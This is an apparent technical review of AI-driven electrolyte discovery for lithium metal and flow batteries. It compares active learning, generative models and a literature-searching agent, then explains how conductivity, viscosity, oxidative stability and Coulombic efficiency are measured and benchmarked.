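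The team studied four of the seven in detail, labelled 6-3, 7-1, 7-15 and 7-16. In cells with iron phosphate cathodes, the four performed similarly to LiFSA in the fluorinated ether F5DEE, one of the best solvents known for lithium metal, and retained capacity slightly better than an electrolyte with four moles of LiFSA per litre of DME. They were less conductive than these two controls, which have published conductivities of 5.0 and 5.7 mS/cm. At 20 °C, 7-1 reached 3.5 mS/cm and the other three reached 0.7 to 1.0 mS/cm.

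The loop optimised only capacity retention. Ma told Dailing that a commercial electrolyte must also meet criteria such as safety and cost, and that future models would need to filter for them. The iron phosphate cathode was also an easy test for ethers.

### What the reviewers objected to

One of the three reviewers repeatedly questioned the starting data, which the manuscript called "high-quality", and asked how much identical cells varied. Ma and colleagues replied that the standard deviation was 5.6% across three cells with the same DME electrolyte and 8.9% across four cells with a fluorinated ether. They called this variation comparable to the literature, although the two published examples they cited had values of about 2.5% and 3.3%.

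Their own table contains a worse case, in which three cells with iron phosphate cathodes and two moles of LiFSA per litre of an ether called iPrEE delivered 93, 97 and 40 mAh/g. The cells may have contained different amounts of electrolyte. If they did not, chance differences in cell assembly can affect capacity more than the choice between two good solvents.

The reviewer also objected that the cells came from several earlier projects, with different salt concentrations, cathodes and temperatures. Only 31 of the 58 cells matched the standard conditions of the later batches. Ma and colleagues argued that the variety would help the model generalise, and that the cells were more consistent than data from the literature because they all came from one laboratory with one procedure. This defence is reasonable for such a small dataset, especially since the model received the salt concentration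 and cathode capacity as inputs.

The reviewer pressed the point about cathodes. Thirteen of the cells had nickel-rich or other nickel-manganese-cobalt cathodes, and some were charged to 4.4 V. At that voltage, the electrolyte can oxidise at the cathode and the products can travel to the lithium, so a cell may fail for reasons that don't arise with iron phosphate cathodes.

The team reran the campaign without those thirteen cells. The model's error for the sixth batch rose only from 0.256 to 0.261 of the theoretical capacity, and the same seven electrolytes ranked highest. Both errors are large, at about a quarter of the theoretical capacity. The rerun also appears to have used solvents that the team had already tested, so it couldn't show whether starting without those cells would have led to different solvents.

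Another reviewer noted that the model suggested types of molecule the team had never tried. Amides made up about 40% of the search space, but hardly any were for sale at a reasonable price. The team bought two expensive ones, and both cells had almost no capacity left after the first cycle. Two failures are weak evidence about such a large class, and Ma and colleagues concede that other types of solvent may still include good candidates.

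The same reviewer suggested extending the method to mixtures. The authors replied that there would be too many, counting 2,450 pairs and 196,000 triples from just 50 solvents. The correct numbers are 1,225 and 19,600. With ten ratios for each, that makes about 208,000 mixtures, fewer than the 380,000 solvents the model had already ranked. Their other reasons are stronger. The model's description of a solvent doesn't include how it interacts with another, and the team had found only ten published results for multi-solvent electrolytes in anode-free cells. They proposed instead to generate a formulation directly from the desired properties, and said they planned to explore this next. ElectrolyteGPT came from the same laboratory, and all four of the active-learning paper's authors worked on it.

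### ByteDance's mixture generator

Before Ma and colleagues' paper came out in September 2025, Yang and colleagues at ByteDance had already described a generator for whole electrolyte mixtures. They built it around a property model that they trained in three stages. First, a graph network learned to describe single molecules from about 241,000 property values, including melting points and viscosities. A second network then learned to combine these descriptions into one for the whole mixture, using about 105,000 simulated electrolytes. Finally, the team tuned the model on 10,407 measured conductivities.

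The model doesn't predict conductivity directly. It predicts the constants in an equation:

σ = (A/η) × c^n₁ × e^(−(B × c^n₂ + D)/(T − T₀))

Here σ is the conductivity, η the viscosity of the solvent blend, c the share of lithium salt and T the temperature. The other symbols are constants for a given set of solvents and salt. If n₁ and n₂ are both 1, conductivity peaks at c = (T − T₀)/B, so the best salt concentration rises with temperature. One run of the model gives the whole curve, and the equation rules out absurd results such as a conductivity that rises indefinitely with more salt.

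The second target is the anion ratio, the share of negative ions among the negative ions and solvent molecules directly around each lithium ion. A high ratio tends to correlate with a better film on lithium metal. Yang and colleagues would have preferred to target Coulombic efficiency but found only a few hundred published values, so they used anion ratios from simulations.

The team generates recipes with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. Given a target conductivity and anion ratio, the model produces a list of numbers that describes a whole electrolyte. A decoder splits this list into descriptions of individual molecules and their proportions. Software then replaces each description with the closest molecule in the team's database.

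The generator learned from recipes that the property model had labelled, so it also learned that model's errors. It worked best when the targets were near the average of those recipes, a conductivity of about 5.6 mS/cm and an anion ratio of 0.27. When the targets were 30 mS/cm and 0.7, its recipes were further from the targets and less varied.

A user can also fix part of the recipe, which is useful for a manufacturer that wants to keep most of an existing electrolyte. After each step, the decoder checks whether the emerging mixture meets the constraint, and the software adjusts the next step accordingly. When the team required more than 20% ethylene carbonate, this guided generation gave 30 times as many successful recipes as generating freely and discarding the failures. When they required more than 20% each of three carbonates, guided generation produced some successes, while free generation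 produced none in over 10,000 attempts.

For the laboratory check, Yang and colleagues requested conductivities of 15 or 20 mS/cm with an anion ratio of 0.3 or 0.5. They kept the recipes that the property model rated closest to the targets, and experts removed any that looked unstable, insoluble or too expensive. Ten of the 11 mixtures they made had conductivities within the target range, a success rate that reflects the whole procedure, including the experts' screening.

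Evidence for the second target is less direct. Raman spectroscopy, which identifies chemical surroundings from scattered laser light, showed that the negative ions were unusually close to lithium in three of the mixtures, all with conductivities near 15 mS/cm. In one blend of four solvents, the shift was larger than in any of the solvents alone, so the combination seems to matter. Yang and colleagues did not test any batteries, so the better surface film is still a prediction.

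### Who was first

Yang and colleagues described their system as the first generative framework for molecular mixtures, "to the best of our knowledge". ByteDance's page for the paper is dated 2 May 2025, and ElectrolyteGPT's paper appeared on 9 April 2026, so ByteDance has the earlier claim to generating complete electrolyte recipes from property targets. This had been possible for about a year when Amanchukwu told UChicago News that "now you can actually generate a complete electrolyte formulation".

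IBM's study is slightly older than ByteDance's and uses the term "generative screening". But its recipes came from random sampling, and the trained model only ranked them.

ElectrolyteGPT's main advance is that it can generate new molecules, although it is unclear whether the model itself has put one into a mixture. ByteDance's system can only choose molecules from its database. Yang and colleagues say that another decoder could turn that system's descriptions into new structures, but they did not build one. Kim and colleagues also tested their results in anode-free cells. ByteDance's system guarantees that the order of the ingredients doesn't affect its property predictions, and its paper reports how error and variety change as the targets become more extreme.

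### Generating only the solvent

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Uppsala University and Chalmers University of Technology published the Generative Solvent Design System (GSDS), which designs solvent molecules but doesn't choose salts or amounts. It builds each molecule as a graph, at each step adding an atom, adding a bond or stopping. The team first trained it on its battery-relevant molecules, then used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to generate molecules similar to those with better scores. The score is a geometric mean over all the requirements.

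To test GSDS, the team withheld all 174 fluorinated or phosphorus-containing solvents on its list of known battery solvents. Without guidance toward such molecules, GSDS rediscovered about 30% of them after generating about 200,000 molecules. It rediscovered a larger share when the score rewarded similarity to the withheld solvents, but that score revealed part of the answer.

The team then asked for fluorinated solvents that bind lithium weakly and fluorine-free solvents with a low dielectric constant, which measures how well a liquid screens charges from each other. Only about 2 in every 10,000 generated molecules passed all the later checks, which included ease of synthesis. Nine of the final candidates are for sale, mostly at high prices. Zhang and colleagues checked the candidates' properties only by calculation, as Deerattrakul and colleagues did with theirs.

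Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for leaving salts and mixtures until later. A solvent's tendency to bind an ion depends on the ion, so a score for lithium may not hold for sodium. In concentrated solutions, conductivity also depends on interactions between ions, which a model of the solvent alone can't capture. Mixtures multiply the number of candidates, and data are already scarce. The team had viscosities for only 664 molecules and dielectric constants for 200, and would like experimental datasets a hundred times larger. The surface film is even harder to model.

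They also doubt that more ingredients are always better, and suggest that some of their fluorine-free ethers could work with only one salt. For those, a solvent generator may be enough. But the fluorinated candidates that serve as diluents are useful only when mixed with another solvent, so someone still has to work out the rest of the formulation.

### Agents that search the literature

A language-model agent can propose an electrolyte for a battery without a dataset of measurements for that battery. According to *AI提出给电池加维生素C，打破人类思维定式，助我国科学家取得突破* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, such an agent found a useful additive for iron-chromium flow batteries. Gu Qinying of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhou Tianhang of China University of Petroleum (Beijing) developed the agent with data from the university and an energy storage company.

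The researchers asked the agent for an additive that would widen the battery's working range, store more energy and cut costs. The agent matched these needs with molecular properties, mechanisms and experimental evidence from across the scientific literature. It narrowed hundreds of thousands of substances to a short list with vitamin C at the top. The researchers were sceptical, but their experiments confirmed that vitamin C worked. It is an antioxidant, which helps keep the dissolved metals in the right charge state, and its oxygen-containing groups affect the reactions at the electrode. With the additive, the battery performs well over a wider range of temperatures.

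Further rounds of suggestions and experiments set the amount of vitamin C, the ratio of iron to chromium and the other ingredients. The new electrolyte is in use at storage plants in Lankao, in Henan province, and Huiyang, in Guangdong. It reportedly raised the plants' storage capacity by 5% and the energy efficiency of the battery stacks by 3.5%, and cut costs by 20%. These figures are for the complete recipe, so they don't show how much vitamin C contributed, and 上观新闻 does not specify the electrolyte used for comparison. Still, this is the only project compared here with a reported result from working power plants.

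Vitamin C is a poor choice for a lithium metal battery because its hydroxyl groups react with the metal, but it suits a flow battery with a water-based electrolyte. A solvent generator trained on lithium-compatible molecules would not have proposed it for that use. The agent's strength was connecting facts from separate fields. *Multi‐Agent‐Network‐Based Idea Generator for Zinc‐Ion Battery Electrolyte Discovery* (Robson, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied a network of agents to zinc electrolytes based on a hydrated salt, another water-related problem. An agent has much less information to draw on when no one has described the molecule.

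### Matching the method to the problem

Active learning is the safest choice when a laboratory has only a few dozen results and its tests are slow and expensive. Ma and colleagues had far too little data to train a generator, but their model still led them to useful solvents because they corrected it with each new batch of results. The laboratory should first build and test duplicates of some of its cells, since the model can't learn differences smaller than the scatter between identical cells. If a laboratory has no results but the chemistry has a large literature, an agent is an inexpensive way to choose the first experiments.

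For mixtures of known components, the choice of method depends mostly on the number of targets. A laboratory that only wants higher conductivity can use a property model to screen random recipes, as IBM's team did, without training a generator. If there are several conflicting targets, or an existing recipe must stay mostly unchanged, too few random recipes will qualify, and a generator like ByteDance's works better. The generator also requires no synthesis, because every ingredient is already in the database.

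Designing new molecules requires a generator such as GSDS or ElectrolyteGPT. GSDS is the more natural choice if the salt is already chosen or the project needs one good solvent, and ElectrolyteGPT is if the solvent and the rest of the formulation have to suit each other. Synthesis is likely to limit progress with either, so a laboratory without synthetic chemists would do better to screen molecules that are for sale.

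Fast tests reduce the need for an accurate model. A robot that measures 100 conductivities a day could test all 3,351 recipes on IBM's shortlist in about five weeks and find the ones the model had scored too low. Active learning still saves time. Noh, Doan and colleagues (2024) paired it with a robotic platform in *An integrated high-throughput robotic platform and active learning approach for accelerated discovery*. *KolTa* (Tang, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested an active-learning method for mixtures by hiding known results and counting how many the method had to reveal. The method needed a median of 348 further measurements to find 80% of the remaining top drug and solvent combinations, about 18% fewer than the fastest competing method. It also did well on simulated electrolyte conductivity data. Hundreds of measurements are manageable for a robot that tests conductivity, but not for a laboratory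 that has to build and cycle a cell each time.

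## Making the generated electrolytes and testing them in cells

Kim and colleagues synthesised solvents that ElectrolyteGPT had generated and mixed formulations from its output. Their abstract reports that the resulting electrolytes "can meet the desired property requirements" and sustained long-term cycling in anode-free cells. Amanchukwu told UChicago News that a number of them performed on par with the state of the art, but the team doesn't claim that any did better.

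Both accounts describe the results without giving figures for the number of candidates, their measured properties or the cells. They don't name the generated molecules or mention any that missed their targets. Amanchukwu refers to "a number of compositions", so others may have done worse.

"Meet" could also mean either coming close to a requested value, such as 5 mS/cm, or reaching at least that value, which is usually all a battery maker wants. A liquid that reached 9 mS/cm when the model was asked for 5 would be a good electrolyte, but it would be weak evidence that the target controls the model's output.

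### From a line of text to a liquid

The model generates candidates much faster than people can test them, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. In its earlier solvent searches, Amanchukwu's laboratory chose partly by price and delivery time. Molecules that nobody has made before can't be bought, so choosing among them depends largely on whether a chemist can see a short way to make them from ingredients that are for sale.

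Many solvents for lithium metal are ethers, and a common way to make an ether is the Williamson synthesis. The ether EMP, from the laboratory's 2026 solvent study, is a convenient example. A chemist could treat 2-methylpropan-1-ol, a cheap alcohol, with sodium hydride, which removes the hydrogen from its hydroxyl group. The resulting ion attacks bromoethane and displaces the bromine:

(CH₃)₂CHCH₂O⁻ + CH₃CH₂Br → (CH₃)₂CHCH₂OCH₂CH₃ + Br⁻

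The chemist could also start from ethanol and attach the branched half as the bromide. That works less well, because the branch partly blocks the attack and more of the bromide turns into an unwanted gas. For a more complicated generated molecule, both orders may fail, and the chemist may need several steps, each of which loses material.

Coin cells, the button-sized cells that laboratories use for most tests, need only about 50 microlitres of electrolyte each, so ten millilitres of solvent is plenty. Purity is harder to achieve. If 1% of the starting alcohol remains in the EMP, 50 microlitres contain about 5 micromoles of it. Each alcohol molecule can react with one lithium atom, so together they could use up 0.13 milliampere-hours (mAh) of lithium. That is nearly 7% of the lithium in an anode-free coin cell with a capacity of 2 mAh, and researchers would probably blame the new solvent for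 the loss. Before building any cells, chemists therefore distil and dry the product and use nuclear magnetic resonance to check it for leftover ingredients.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for an electrolyte with a conductivity of 5 mS/cm at 25 °C, a viscosity of 3 mPa·s, an oxidative stability of 4.5 V and a Coulombic efficiency (CE) of 99.5%. The model generates a formulation with 1.5 moles of LiFSI per litre in a blend of DME and a new ether. This candidate and all its readings are imaginary, but a real one would go through much the same tests. The researcher mixes the electrolyte in a glovebox filled with argon, because lithium salts absorb water from the air.

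To make ten millilitres of the solution, the researcher puts 2.81 grams of LiFSI in a flask and adds the solvent blend up to the ten-millilitre mark. Pouring ten millilitres of blend onto the salt instead would give roughly 11.3 millilitres of solution at 1.3 moles per litre, and the researcher would then be testing a recipe that the model did not propose. The liquid also has to stay clear for some days, since a salt can dissolve at first and crystallise later.

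### Conductivity by impedance

To measure conductivity, the researcher fills a small cell that has two inert metal electrodes and applies an alternating voltage of a few millivolts. Under a steady voltage, the ions would pile up at the electrodes, which they can't enter, and the current would fade to almost nothing however well the liquid conducted.

The layers of ions at the electrodes behave like a capacitor in series with the liquid's resistance. At frequency f, the total opposition to the current, called the impedance, has the size

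|Z| = √(R² + 1/(2πfC)²)

where R is the resistance of the liquid and C the capacitance of the electrodes. If C is 10 microfarads, the second term contributes about 1,600 ohms at 10 hertz but only 0.16 ohms at 100,000 hertz. The instrument sweeps through a range of frequencies, and the researcher reads R from the high end, where the capacitor hardly matters.

Converting R to a conductivity requires the cell's length divided by its area, L/A. Measuring this with a ruler is inaccurate because current spreads around the edges of the electrodes, so the researcher calibrates the cell with a salt solution of known conductivity. If a solution of 1.41 mS/cm has a resistance of 709 ohms, L/A is 1.00 per centimetre. The imaginary candidate has a resistance of 208 ohms in the same cell, so its conductivity is 4.8 mS/cm, 4% below its target.

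A 4% gap is too small to count as a miss. Conductivity typically changes by about 2% per degree near room temperature, so a laboratory at 20 °C would measure about 4.3 mS/cm for the same liquid. It helps to measure at several temperatures, as in *Glycerol Triacetate-Based Flame Retardant High-Temperature Electrolyte for the Lithium-Ion Battery*, which presents the results on an Arrhenius plot of the logarithm of conductivity against the inverse of temperature. A point well off the curve can indicate a bad reading or salt crystallising in the cold. The same study found that a commercial electrolyte evaporated significantly even at room temperature. In an open cell, evaporation raises the salt concentration during the measurement.

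Some laboratories measure conductivity in a coin cell with a plastic separator soaked in electrolyte. The layer of liquid is so thin that its resistance may be well under an ohm, so the cell's metal contacts can account for a large part of the measured resistance. The separator's winding pores also lengthen the ions' path, so the result depends on both the liquid and the separator.

Even a perfect conductivity reading overstates how well the electrolyte delivers lithium, because impedance measurements include current carried by negative ions. If lithium ions carry 40% of the current in the imaginary candidate, they account for about 1.9 of its 4.8 mS/cm. Limited conductivity has constrained some batteries, including anode-free cells, according to *High‐Conductivity Electrolytes Screened Using Fragment‐ and Composition‐Aware Deep Learning*.

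### Viscosity and wetting

A rotational viscometer holds a thin layer of liquid between a fixed plate and a turning cone and measures the force needed to keep the cone turning. Viscosity is the force per unit area divided by the rate at which the liquid shears. Another instrument times a ball as it rolls down a tilted tube of the liquid. Calculating viscosity from that time also requires the liquid's density, because a denser liquid buoys the ball up more and slows it even at the same viscosity.

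If the candidate's viscosity measures 3.6 mPa·s, 20% above its target, the researcher should repeat the measurement in a sealed instrument before concluding that the candidate missed the target. DME is volatile, and a thin layer of electrolyte with an open edge can lose enough DME in a few minutes to thicken noticeably.

Viscosity is also an imperfect guide to wetting, one of the main reasons for measuring it. In a simple model of a porous material, the depth x that a liquid reaches after time t is given by

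x² = γ r cos θ × t / (2η)

where γ is the liquid's surface tension, r the radius of the pores and η the viscosity. The angle θ is the one at which a drop's edge meets the solid, and it is small if the liquid spreads easily. With θ near zero, the candidate would soak in twice as fast as an equally viscous liquid with θ at 60°. Above 90° a liquid does not enter at all without pressure, however runny it is. Pan and colleagues list poor wetting of electrodes and separators among the practical problems of highly concentrated electrolytes, alongside high viscosity. A generator that has only a viscosity target addresses one of these two problems.

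### Oxidative stability by sweep or hold

In a voltage sweep, the researcher places an inert electrode in the electrolyte, raises its voltage steadily and records the current. The current stays low until the electrolyte starts to give up electrons, then climbs. The glycerol triacetate study ran its scan in a three-electrode cell, which makes the voltage measurement more reliable. The reaction happens at one electrode, a second completes the circuit, and a third serves as the reference. Almost no current flows through the reference, so its voltage stays steady.

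The current climbs gradually, so the voltage limit depends on the current the researcher chooses as the threshold. Suppose the candidate's current reaches 0.01 milliamperes per square centimetre (mA/cm²) at 4.50 V and grows tenfold with every further 0.12 V. A laboratory that uses a threshold of 0.01 mA/cm² reports a limit of 4.50 V, which matches the target, while one that uses 0.1 mA/cm² reports 4.62 V from the same curve.

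A sweep also passes each voltage quickly. At 1 millivolt per second, it spends less than two minutes between 4.4 and 4.5 V, whereas a battery may stay near its upper limit for hours in every cycle. On the same curve, the current at 4.38 V is 0.001 mA/cm², which would count as zero in the sweep. Over 100 hours, that current adds up to 0.1 mAh/cm², or 2.5% of the charge in a cathode that stores 4 mAh/cm².

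Alternatively, the researcher can hold the voltage for hours at each of several levels and record the current that continues to flow. With a real cathode in the cell, the test also includes the effects of the cathode's much larger surface and any reactions that its metals speed up. This leakage current may be far greater than on smooth metal, or it may fade as a protective film forms. However, the movement of the cathode's own lithium also produces current at first, so the researcher has to wait for that current to fade before attributing the rest to the electrolyte.

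Tests on inert electrodes also miss corrosion of the aluminium foil under the cathode, which can occur at high voltage in electrolytes with salts such as LiFSI. Pan and colleagues note that highly concentrated electrolytes, including those thinned with a diluent, suppress this corrosion, but ordinary dilute ones do not. A sweep on platinum could give both kinds the same limit, so a battery chemist would repeat it on aluminium.

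Comparing the result with the model's target also requires checking whether the model learned from calculated values. These often come from the energy of a molecule's most loosely held electrons. This energy is useful for ranking molecules but doesn't correspond directly to a voltage in a sweep.

### Coulombic efficiency on copper

To measure CE, researchers usually pair copper foil with a thick piece of lithium. They plate a known charge of lithium onto the copper, then reverse the current to strip it off until the voltage jumps, which means the current can't remove any more lithium. The share recovered is the CE for that cycle. The thick lithium keeps the supply from running out, so only losses on the copper affect the result.

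There are two main procedures. In the cycling method, the researcher repeats this hundreds of times and averages the results. In the Aurbach method, named after the battery chemist Doron Aurbach, the researcher plates a reserve of lithium, cycles only part of it several times, and strips everything at the end:

CE = (n × Q_c + Q_s) / (n × Q_c + Q_r)

Here Q_r is the reserve, Q_c the charge in each of the n short cycles and Q_s the charge recovered in the final strip. Suppose the researcher plates a 5 mAh reserve of lithium using the imaginary candidate, runs ten cycles of 1 mAh and recovers 4.90 mAh at the end. The researcher has plated 15 mAh in total and lost 0.10 mAh, so the CE is 14.90/15, or 99.33%.

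The target was 99.5%, which would have required a final reading of 4.925 mAh. At a current of 0.5 mA, the strip lasts almost ten hours, and reaching the target would have taken three more minutes. A final reading of 4.95 mAh, 1% higher than the 4.90 mAh that gives 99.33%, would give 99.67%. By the compounding formula for anode-free cells, capacity stays above 80% for 33 cycles at 99.33% and for 66 at 99.67%. A single test therefore isn't enough to tell whether this candidate met its target.

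Pan and colleagues describe the Aurbach method as a quick evaluation and the cycling method as the way to assess long-term stability. The two methods also put different demands on the surface film. In the Aurbach method, some lithium remains on the copper until the end, so new lithium mostly deposits on existing lithium. In the cycling method, the copper is bare again after each strip, much like the nearly bare copper in a fully discharged anode-free cell.

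Averages from the cycling method can also be misleading. Pan and colleagues found that some published averages leave out the early cycles and that electrolytes with excellent averages can have poor first cycles. If the first cycle returns 90% of its lithium and each of the next 99 returns 99.5%, the average is still 99.4%, but an anode-free cell would have lost a tenth of its lithium in the first cycle.

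They also found electrolytes whose CE fluctuated by more than their average loss, which suggests that the film was unstable. CE can rise above 100% when dead lithium from earlier cycles reconnects. It can also read too high when a fine lithium filament connects the electrodes. Electrons cross through the filament, so the voltage may never jump to mark the end of stripping, and the instrument keeps recording charge. Because an electrolyte that is about to fail can show a nearly perfect CE, researchers also have to check the voltage curve for each cycle.

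### Cycling in anode-free cells

In the final test, the researcher assembles a cell from a cathode, a separator soaked in the electrolyte and bare copper, then repeatedly charges it to an upper voltage limit and discharges it to a lower one. Conductivity, oxidation, wetting and lithium loss all affect the capacity, so a good result is more convincing than good results in four separate tests. A bad result is harder to interpret, but discharging the cell more slowly can help identify the cause. If most of the missing capacity returns at low current, the cell's resistance has risen; otherwise, the cell has probably lost lithium or its cathode has degraded.

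The percentage of capacity a cell retains depends on which earlier measurement it is compared with. Suppose a cell takes in 2.0 mAh in its first charge, then delivers 1.8 mAh in its third cycle and 1.5 mAh in its hundredth. By the hundredth cycle, it has kept 83% of its third-cycle capacity but returns only 75% of the lithium that left the cathode in the first charge. Either figure is legitimate if the report states which one it uses.

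The cathode and the upper voltage limit determine how demanding the test is for the electrolyte. Kim and colleagues call their anode-free batteries "energy-dense", which could refer to a high-voltage cathode or to the absence of spare lithium. In the laboratory's earlier active-learning work, most anode-free cells had iron phosphate cathodes. Long cycling with those would be good evidence that a generated electrolyte protects lithium metal, but would hardly test whether it meets the model's oxidative stability target. The same number of cycles with a nickel-rich cathode would be evidence of both lithium protection and oxidative stability.

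## Deciding whether a new electrolyte matches the best

Whether ElectrolyteGPT's compositions performed on par with the state of the art depends on what the team compared them with. Amanchukwu told UChicago News that the compositions "can mimic what some of the best scientists have done", but neither the announcement nor Kim and colleagues' abstract names a comparison electrolyte. Several electrolytes could count as state of the art in 2026, and their cells last for very different lengths of time.

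### The benchmarks

Ordinary lithium-ion cells are the hardest to match. They last up to thousands of cycles and store at least 270 watt-hours per kilogram, according to Pan and colleagues. The landmark results they list for lithium metal include a pouch cell (a flat cell sealed in foil, like a phone battery) that kept 76% of its capacity after 600 cycles. Anode-free cells with liquid electrolytes are further behind. In the critical review *Anode‐Free Cell Concepts* (2026), Menkin, Ayerbe and colleagues say that these cells need an average Coulombic efficiency (CE) above 99.9% and that nobody has yet sustained it over long cycling. The best result they list for a liquid electrolyte is 200 cycles before capacity fell to 80%. Some cells with solid electrolytes have passed 1,000 cycles, though Samsung's did so at 60 °C and under pressure.

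The four leading families of liquid electrolyte include concentrated electrolytes, which contain more than three moles of salt per litre, so few solvent molecules are left to react with the lithium. A typical example, 4 moles of LiFSI per litre of DME, has a CE of 99.1%. Diluted versions, called localised high-concentration electrolytes, contain between one and two moles of salt per litre overall. Fluorinated ethers such as F5DEE bind lithium so weakly that negative ions stay close to it even at about one mole of salt per litre.

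The fourth family uses carbonate solvents and two salts. Menkin and colleagues call one electrolyte in this family the benchmark for anode-free cells. It has 0.6 moles per litre each of LiDFOB and lithium tetrafluoroborate (LiBF4) in a blend of fluoroethylene carbonate (FEC) and diethyl carbonate (DEC).

Most of these designs aim for a surface film rich in lithium fluoride, but finding fluoride in the film doesn't prove that an electrolyte is good. Menkin and colleagues cite experiments by Hobold and colleagues in which high CE correlated most strongly with lithium oxide. Kim and Cha (2026) argue in *Redefining LiF as a Nanostructured Building Block for Interphase Engineering* that the arrangement of the fluoride matters more than the amount, since a thick layer blocks lithium ions.

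The results below are for anode-free cells with liquid electrolytes and come from Menkin and colleagues. M means moles per litre. NMC is a nickel-manganese-cobalt cathode, and the digits after it give the proportions of the three metals.

| Electrolyte | Cathode and its charge per area | Other conditions | Capacity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 M LiFSI in DME | Iron phosphate, 1.6 mAh/cm² | Acid-washed copper, 0.2 mA/cm² | 60% after 50 cycles |
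| 0.6 M LiDFOB, 0.6 M LiBF4 in FEC/DEC | NMC532, 2.4 mAh/cm² | Pouch, 75 kPa | 80% after 90 cycles |
| 1 M LiFSI in FDMB, a fluorinated ether | NMC532, 3.0 mAh/cm² | Pouch, 250 kPa | 80% after 100 cycles |
| 2 M LiDFOB, 1.4 M LiBF4 in FEC/DEC | NMC532, 3.1 mAh/cm² | Pouch, 40 °C, 1,170 kPa | 80% after 200 cycles |
| 2 M LiDFOB, 1.4 M LiBF4 in FEC/DEC | NMC811, 5.0 mAh/cm² | Pouch, 25 °C, lithium seed layer | 70% after 74 cycles |

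The cells in the last two rows have the same electrolyte. One took 200 cycles to lose a fifth of its capacity, and the other lost nearly a third in 74 cycles. The cathode, temperature, pressure and first charge all differed, so a new electrolyte that reached 100 cycles could look excellent or mediocre depending on which row its inventors compared it with.

Some "anode-free" results also depend on spare lithium. One cell in the review kept 88.5% of its capacity after 300 cycles, but its makers had plated 10 mAh/cm² of lithium onto the copper beforehand, 5.6 times as much as the cathode held. By the reserve formula for lithium metal cells, a CE of 98.1% would be enough for that reserve to last 300 cycles. Stopping each discharge early also leaves a reserve. Gervillie-Mouravieff (2024), in *Deciphering the impact of the active lithium reservoir in anode-free pouch cells*, measured such reserves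 in commercial pouch cells and explored changing them by adjusting the ratio of charge to discharge.

### Two CE figures that don't compare

Menkin and colleagues found no agreed way to calculate CE or to choose which cycles to report, and some papers confuse CE with capacity retention. They conclude that studies cannot be compared quantitatively. Two results from Pan and colleagues' list illustrate the problem. Both come from the cycling method, with copper against thick lithium.

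| | 7 M LiFSI in FEC | 1 M LiFSI in FDME |
|---|---|---|
| Reported CE | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Current | 0.25 mA/cm² | 0.5 mA/cm² |
| Lithium plated per cycle | 0.5 mAh/cm² | 1 mAh/cm² |
| Cycles averaged | 300 to 400 | 5 to 300 |
| First-cycle CE | 89% | 97.6% |
| Fluctuation | About ±1.5 points | Under ±0.5 points |

The FEC electrolyte appears to lose little more than half as much lithium per cycle as the FDME electrolyte, but its average covers only cycles 300 to 400, and it lost 11% in the first cycle. If both electrolytes were used in anode-free cells and kept their reported averages from the second cycle onward, the FEC cell would complete 27 cycles before it fell below 80% of the lithium first plated, and the FDME cell would complete 29. By cycle 300, the FEC cell would have barely a quarter of its lithium left, so the battery would be useless before it reached the hundred cycles in which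 the electrolyte performed best.

The difference in current probably favours the FEC electrolyte, because slower plating tends to be more even, but the difference in capacity may disadvantage it. An electrolyte that lost 0.003 mAh/cm² in every cycle, however much lithium it plated, would have a CE of 99.4% at 0.5 mAh/cm² and 99.7% at 1 mAh/cm². Correcting for this requires knowing how much of the loss is fixed. The choice of test method alone could account for nearly all of the gap, since FDME reached 99.52% in the Aurbach test.

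One remedy is to compare only similar tests. *Data-driven electrolyte design for lithium metal anodes* (Kim, Oyakhire and colleagues, 2023) collected 150 CE values and accepted only tests with currents of 0.4 to 1 mA/cm² and capacities of 0.5 to 1 mAh/cm². That rule would exclude the FEC result but still allow tests that average CE over different sets of cycles, so the safest comparison is to test a benchmark electrolyte alongside the new one, with the same procedure and equipment.

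FDME appears to be the same solvent as the FDMB in the anode-free table. If so, its half-cell results predict 31 cycles to 80% capacity by the cycling method and 46 by the Aurbach method, but the pouch cell lasted 100. Pressure may have helped, and the cycle count may have started after the initial losses. The prediction is closer for 4 M LiFSI in DME, where a CE of 99.1% implies 64% of capacity after 50 cycles and the anode-free cell kept 60%.

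Soft shorts, in which a fine lithium filament carries part of the current, can also make a result look better than it is. Menkin and colleagues say that soft shorts can produce the flat, rectangular voltage curves that many researchers take as evidence of stable cycling. They also suspect soft shorts when CE exceeds 100% after a rest, which others have attributed to dead lithium reconnecting. Measuring impedance at several temperatures can help distinguish a short from genuine plating, but researchers have to do this while the cell is running, because the filament may disappear before they open the cell.

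### From a coin cell to a usable battery

A coin cell test is cheap and fast, but it is less demanding on the electrolyte than a practical battery in several ways. First, it moves less lithium. A typical CE test moves 1 mAh/cm² back and forth, which is a layer of metal about 5 micrometres thick. In a cell with a 5 mAh/cm² cathode, the layer is 24 micrometres thick and can grow more unevenly. Batteries need such thick cathodes because the foils and separator add weight without storing energy. In Menkin and colleagues' model, a cell with a 6 mAh/cm² cathode stores more than 450 watt-hours per kilogram. Removing the lithium foil saves space but hardly changes the energy per kilogram.

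Coin cells also contain far more electrolyte for their capacity. A 2 mAh coin cell with 50 microlitres has 25 millilitres per ampere-hour, while the pouch cells that reached 200 cycles had about 2.2. Reactions with lithium use up the liquid, so a coin cell can keep running long after a practical cell with the same electrolyte would have dried out.

A pouch has no rigid case, and its layers swell and shrink as lithium plates and dissolves. Outside pressure keeps the deposited lithium dense, but the 1,170 kPa used in the 200-cycle test would be hard to provide in a product. On a phone battery measuring 6 by 9 centimetres, that pressure equals the weight of about 640 kilograms. The liquid-electrolyte lithium prototypes in Menkin and colleagues' table hold less than half an ampere-hour, roughly a tenth of a phone battery's capacity, and the reviewers call for tests on cells above one ampere-hour.

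The cathode also affects the lithium electrode. Kwon, Svirinovsky-Arbeli and Hestenes (*Elucidating the role of cathode identity*, 2024) used nuclear magnetic resonance to track dead lithium and film growth in working anode-free cells. They attributed the losses with a nickel-rich cathode to high-voltage breakdown of the electrolyte, which doesn't occur with iron phosphate.

Temperature also matters, because the 200-cycle result came from a cell at 40 °C and cold can lower CE. Pan and colleagues list an ether electrolyte whose CE fell from 99.0% at room temperature to 98.0% at −50 °C, which doubles the loss per cycle.

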